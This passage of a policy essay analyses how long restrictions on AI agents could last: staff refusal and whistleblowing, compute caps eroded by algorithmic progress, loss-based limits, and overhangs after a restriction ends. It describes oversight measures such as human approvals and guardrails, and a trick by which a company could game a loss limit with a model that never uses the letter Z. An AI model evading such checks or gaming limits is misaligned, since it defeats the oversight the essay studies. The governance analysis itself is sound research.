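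The engineers paid less attention to wider effects such as lost jobs, and were more hesitant about precautions that delayed the product or made it less valuable. Yet many of the controls they used made the agents less autonomous, for example by restricting their actions or adding human oversight. So engineers already limit agents' autonomy when doing so protects the business. A norm could plausibly make those limits more common and consistent, but it would face much more resistance if it required limits that protected only people outside the business.

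These developers worked at one company, and all of them had already tried to reduce the risks of agents. Engineers elsewhere may care less.

### Whether refusal would stop the work

Staff at AI companies have occasionally had great power over their employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Their threat was credible because there were so many of them and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But they used that power to reinstate an executive the board no longer trusted.

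Google's staff won a less lasting restriction. In 2018, thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the project, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025, almost seven years after making it.

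Automation could make refusal even weaker. Axios reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Suppose a project needs 100 units of work a week and people do all of it. If 10% of them refuse, the project takes about 11% longer. If AI does 80 units and people do the other 20, the same refusal removes only two units, and the project takes about 2% longer. Half the staff would have to refuse to cause the same 11% delay.

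This exaggerates the change if the work left to people is a bottleneck. People still choose many of the experiments and decide which results to trust. If AI can't continue without those decisions, losing 10% of the staff could make the project take 11% longer. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of this other work it can do. But one professor told Field and colleagues that once humans become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means", and expected researchers to become "irrelevant" as AI improved itself.

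Refusal also changes who remains at the companies. In October 2026, Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose skills and some of their reputation, and groups such as LawZero might gain staff. If only a few did, the companies could replace them with people who worried less about safety, and fewer people would remain to object to a dangerous decision. Leaving is most effective when many people leave together or when the person leaving is very hard to replace.

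An engineer who refuses alone to build autonomous agents faces much the same problem as a company that adopts a safer design alone. The engineer gives up a salary and perhaps valuable stock, while everyone benefits from any added safety. A norm of refusal therefore depends on a large part of the staff accepting that loss, on employers being unable to replace them quickly with people or AI, and on staff at rival companies refusing too.

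### Employees as inspectors

Reporting a breach is less demanding than refusing to work. It could also reveal how a company uses agents in its own laboratories, which regulators and rivals can't easily see.

Suppose a company has promised to keep its research agents inside a sealed network, and 200 employees would know if it broke the promise. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a breach within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This is much higher than the one-in-four chance of detection used in the earlier example of two rival companies. But if automation cut the number of people who knew to 20, the chance of a report would fall to about 18%.

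The real chance could be lower, because the same fear of dismissal might silence everyone. He Jiankui's case shows that even people who know about a serious breach may say nothing in public. Legal protection would help, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Whoever receives the report must also be able to act on it, and a professional society usually can't.

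Reporting violations works best when the rule is specific. A worried engineer can more easily identify a violation of "don't let an agent change its own permissions" than of "don't build dangerous agents," which requires arguing with a manager about what is dangerous. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. An employee could then report that the company was running an agent more autonomously than its certificate allowed, and customers could refuse to buy agents without one.

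A norm like this would be a small burden on companies if it covered only a few practices that most engineers already consider reckless. It could support a law or an agreement on bounded AI as long as enough people remained close to the work to notice a breach. It would do much less to sustain tools that wait for a person at every step, because most engineers don't think it is wrong to build an agent that acts without waiting.

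## How long could such an arrangement last?

A restriction on AI needs to last only as long as its purpose requires, and its supporters have different purposes. Some want to restrict agents temporarily, until researchers have better ways to make them safe. Others want a renewable restriction, which legislators would review at intervals and then keep, change or drop. A third option is a permanent ban on some kind of system.

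| Aim | How long it must last | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Until better safety methods exist | Evidence that people can control a very capable agent |
| Renewable restriction | From each review to the next | A review that finds it no longer worth the cost |
| Permanent ban | As long as anyone could build the system | Nothing |

A temporary arrangement needs an ending condition that people can recognise. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for shared standards based on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would not cross a limit on loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. They could then move to the next limit. But someone has to decide when they have reached the milestone, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point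 out that Pachocki doesn't say who. A fixed expiry date would remove the need for that decision, but the arrangement might then end before the safety methods are ready.

A renewable restriction lasts only if it is renewed at every review. If it had a 90% chance of renewal at each yearly review, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With a review every five years, the chance would be 81%, but the details would be badly out of date by the end of each period. One solution is to let a regulator change the numerical details without reopening the whole law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

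Aguirre doesn't ask for permanence, which is much harder to achieve. A ban with only a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. A ban on one action, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, might last that long because few people would gain by breaking it, but a ban on building a kind of system would have to keep up with every improvement in computing.

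### How fast a compute cap wears out

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is adjustable. It would have to be, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then holding capability constant for *t* years means lowering the cap to

10²⁷ ÷ *g*^*t*.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which *g* was 2.5. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 98, so the cap would have to fall to about 10²⁵.

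Estimates for language models are mostly higher and vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites earlier work that found a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the least computation any model has used to reach a given level of ability, and finds much faster progress.

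The last column of the table shows when a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²², which 16 H100s can perform in about a week.

| Yearly factor | Cap needed after five years | Time until 16 H100s could train the model in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (image recognition) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 12.6 years |
| 2.83 (language models, earlier estimate) | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 11.1 years |
| 6 (language models, later estimate) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.4 years |
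| 60 (catching up with earlier models) | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 years |

A single H100 could perform 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 20 minutes, so progress by a factor of 60 a year probably can't continue for five years. Some of that progress may also come from training small models on the output of large ones, which Aguirre's broader count would partly correct for. A factor of 6 a year is more reasonable for planning. If that rate is right, a government that relied on the image-recognition figure would leave the cap almost 80 times too high after five years.

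The erosion might be slower if the cap stopped training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two advances that save more computation in larger training runs. These were the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If future advances also depend on scale, they will help less under a cap.

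But a cap on training runs does little to slow the algorithmic research that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow such research dramatically. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some AI research.

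They could do this by limiting the computation that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If a law cut research computation to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 35% of its usual speed. A yearly improvement by a factor of 6 would become one of 1.9, and after five years the cap would have to fall only to about 4 × 10²⁵, instead of 1.3 × 10²³. The law would also slow research into better medical tools, unless the regulator could distinguish those experiments from the ones it wanted to limit.

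Two further changes weaken a cap. Aguirre notes that the same computing performance has cost about 30% less each year. Combined with his factor of 2.5, that trend would cut the cost of training a model from $1 billion today to about $1.7 million in five years, so many more people could afford to break the rule. Models can also do better by using more computation while they answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it.

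Lowering a cap is also awkward once developers have legally trained models above the new level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A government that then lowered its cap to 10²⁵ FLOP would have to exempt those models or take them away from their users.

### The acceleration since early 2026

All these calculations assume a steady rate, but recent evidence points to a faster one. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation non-profit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

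If a compute cap eroded faster by the same factor, it would lose as much in eight and a half months as it otherwise would in five years. Even with the old image-recognition figure, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to 10²⁵ in that time.

That is a worst case, because developers can lower loss by using more computation as well as by using it better. The comparison also starts from an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made its products much better. So capability can rise while loss stays the same, and a sevenfold change in one needn't mean a sevenfold change in the other.

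*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, offers a simpler explanation of the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate should soon fall. A few more months of data would help settle this, but a legislature writing a cap now can't assume that either rate will last.

AI could also speed up its own improvement. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improved. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. In the fast cases, no schedule for lowering a cap would work for long.

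A limit on loss avoids part of the problem, because it applies to the trained model however little computation went into it. But a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have held back OpenAI's products before 2026. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They also show that a company could cheat with a model that never used the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

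### What weakens a rule and what strengthens it

Technical progress also raises the reward for cheating. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 each year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At that rate, the machine's share of the bill in the 60-step example would fall from $6 to about 46 cents in a year. The agent would then cost about $10.50 and the tool about $60.50, making the tool almost six times as expensive as the agent instead of four times.

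The tool would still cost $50 more per job, so a company would gain no more than before by skipping the approvals on one job. But cheaper agents will do more jobs. If a company did ten times as many, it would gain ten times as much by cheating. Deterring it would take a penalty ten times as large, so a fine that legislators set at a fixed dollar amount would soon be too small.

Companies will lobby against the rule as well. Aguirre observes that they often say they support reasonable regulation and then oppose almost every specific bill. Opponents can also work through another level of government. In 2025, some tried to block state AI regulation in the United States without passing federal rules to replace it, which Mowshowitz calls absurd.

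A successful rule also removes some of the evidence that people need it. In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities dealing. It repealed the main barriers in 1999, when few voters remembered the failures. If a rule on agents prevented accidents for ten years, voters would see the burden of approvals every day but might never see a disaster it had prevented.

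Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it. Company influence is reversible, so a defeat by lobbyists may last only until the next election. Public dependence on AI is difficult to reverse, and millions of people have already set up personal agents. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. By this reasoning, a government that isn't yet ready to restrict agents should still worry about published weights and widely scattered chips, because those could make it impossible to restrict agents later.

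Other forces make a rule more likely to last as it ages. One is that companies have already paid to comply. Suppose a bank spends $20 million on a system that holds agents' payments until customers approve them, and then $1 million a year to run it. Before the rule takes effect, the bank has a strong reason to oppose the rule. A few years later, repeal would save the bank only $1 million a year.

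Some companies will profit from the rule. After countries agreed in 1987 to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer, DuPont, the largest producer, developed substitutes and stood to gain from stricter limits on the old gases. Auditors, insurers and companies that sell guardrails could become a similar lobby for rules on agents. They would also have a reason to defend rules that no longer did any good, which matters because the arrangement is supposed to be temporary.

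Public opinion could help too. Aguirre writes that large majorities want slower and more careful AI development, though the same people may still want AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking holidays. He expects the political will for his plan to come from either intense public education or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". The incidents of 2026 were much smaller, but the employees' petition, the White House Accord and Anthropic's training delay followed within months. Such a reaction can get a rule adopted, but the rule will last longer if companies make the necessary changes before attention moves elsewhere.

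### The dispute over how many years are needed

Even a durable arrangement is useless if it ends before the safety research is done. Amodei believes people can build powerful AI safely, and writes that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small". He wants to slow development, but thinks stopping it would be impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits, such as treatments for diseases. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was impossible.

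Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They would end the restriction once there was high confidence that developers could build the dangerous systems safely.

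Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but does not agree that they will still do so for much more capable ones.

Part of the dispute may be about how much risk is acceptable. People who agree about every fact could still want restrictions of very different lengths. Gan assumes, in a model of three labs, that a year of safety research cuts the hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, it would take a little over two years to cut the hazard to a tenth, and almost seven to cut it to a thousandth.

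But 36% is an illustrative input, and nobody can reliably measure how much safer a year of research has made AI. That uncertainty is a good reason to end the arrangement when a condition is met rather than on a set date. A temporary arrangement that Amodei expected to need for two years could then stay in place if he turned out to be wrong.

Whether American companies stop completely or slow down gradually, each year of delay in reaching a given capability takes a year off their lead over China. By Amodei's account, that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So unless export controls or an agreement also slowed China, the lead probably wouldn't cover even the extra year or two he wants, let alone the many years Lifland wants. A narrow rule on products might avoid this problem because it would hardly slow research, but for the same reason it would give safety researchers little extra time.

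### Which designs last longest

Rules that define a safe system by how much computation it uses lose their effect fastest, because increasingly capable agents will fit below the threshold. Rules about actions, such as requiring a human to check large payments, last longer because they apply however little computation the agent needed.

The tools most likely to survive are those that ask for approval only before risky actions, because customers barely notice the delay and it doesn't grow as machines get faster.

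How long limits on bounded AI remain useful depends on what they measure. If an agent is limited to ten minutes and its successor works ten times as fast, the successor can take ten times as many actions under the same limit. A limit on the number of actions wouldn't loosen like this, though each action might achieve more. A spending limit would remain useful longest, since inflation would make it slightly stricter every year.

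Scientist AI has an advantage as a guardrail because its main running cost is computation. In the earlier example, the guardrail's checks on 1,000 actions cost $200. A year later, at Roodman's rate, checks of the same quality would cost about $15, while the cost of human reviews would stay the same. The saving would be smaller for a guardrail that had to match each new agent.

All these designs would lose protection if anyone could run an unrestricted agent at home. Barnett points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Only rules enforced elsewhere, such as at banks and pharmacies, would still restrain an agent run at home.

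### If a restriction ends suddenly

When a restriction ends, it can leave an overhang of chips or methods that developers have built up but not fully used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year chips improve by a factor of about 1.5, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give about a tenfold increase each year. After three years at a fixed limit, developers could therefore carry out a training run effectively about 1,000 times as large as the law had allowed.

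The jump might be smaller. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, less than the 3.75 implied by those estimates for chips and spending. If algorithms still improved by a factor of 3 a year, the jump would be a little under 500-fold. If the law had also stopped algorithmic research completely, growth in computing capacity alone would make the jump about 18-fold.

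A rule on design could leave a different overhang. Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, because newer hardware does this work more efficiently. If that continued for three years, companies could run about 97 times as many agents. If a law had required those chips to run tools instead of agents during that time, companies could change the permissions within minutes once it ended. A very large number of agents could then start work before anyone had closely watched a small number.

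Fear that an agreement will end suddenly can also weaken it before it begins. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a treaty collapsed, American companies could probably expand faster, so China might want more chips before it signed.

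A restriction can still be useful despite an overhang. Suppose developers would reach a dangerous capability in two years without a restriction. If one held them at today's level for three years and they then caught up in six months, they would reach it 18 months later than otherwise. Safety researchers would gain that time, but they would have only six months, instead of two years, to study the models in between. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a restriction harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents.

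They also note that governments could avoid much of the danger by raising a limit on computation gradually. If developers could use 1,000 times the permitted computation, a regulator might spend six months on tests, raise the limit tenfold and repeat. Because the technology would keep improving tenfold each year, the limit would catch up with what developers could use after six rises, or three years. A law that expired would give the regulator no power to do this, so an arrangement with a fixed end date would need a second law ready to replace it.
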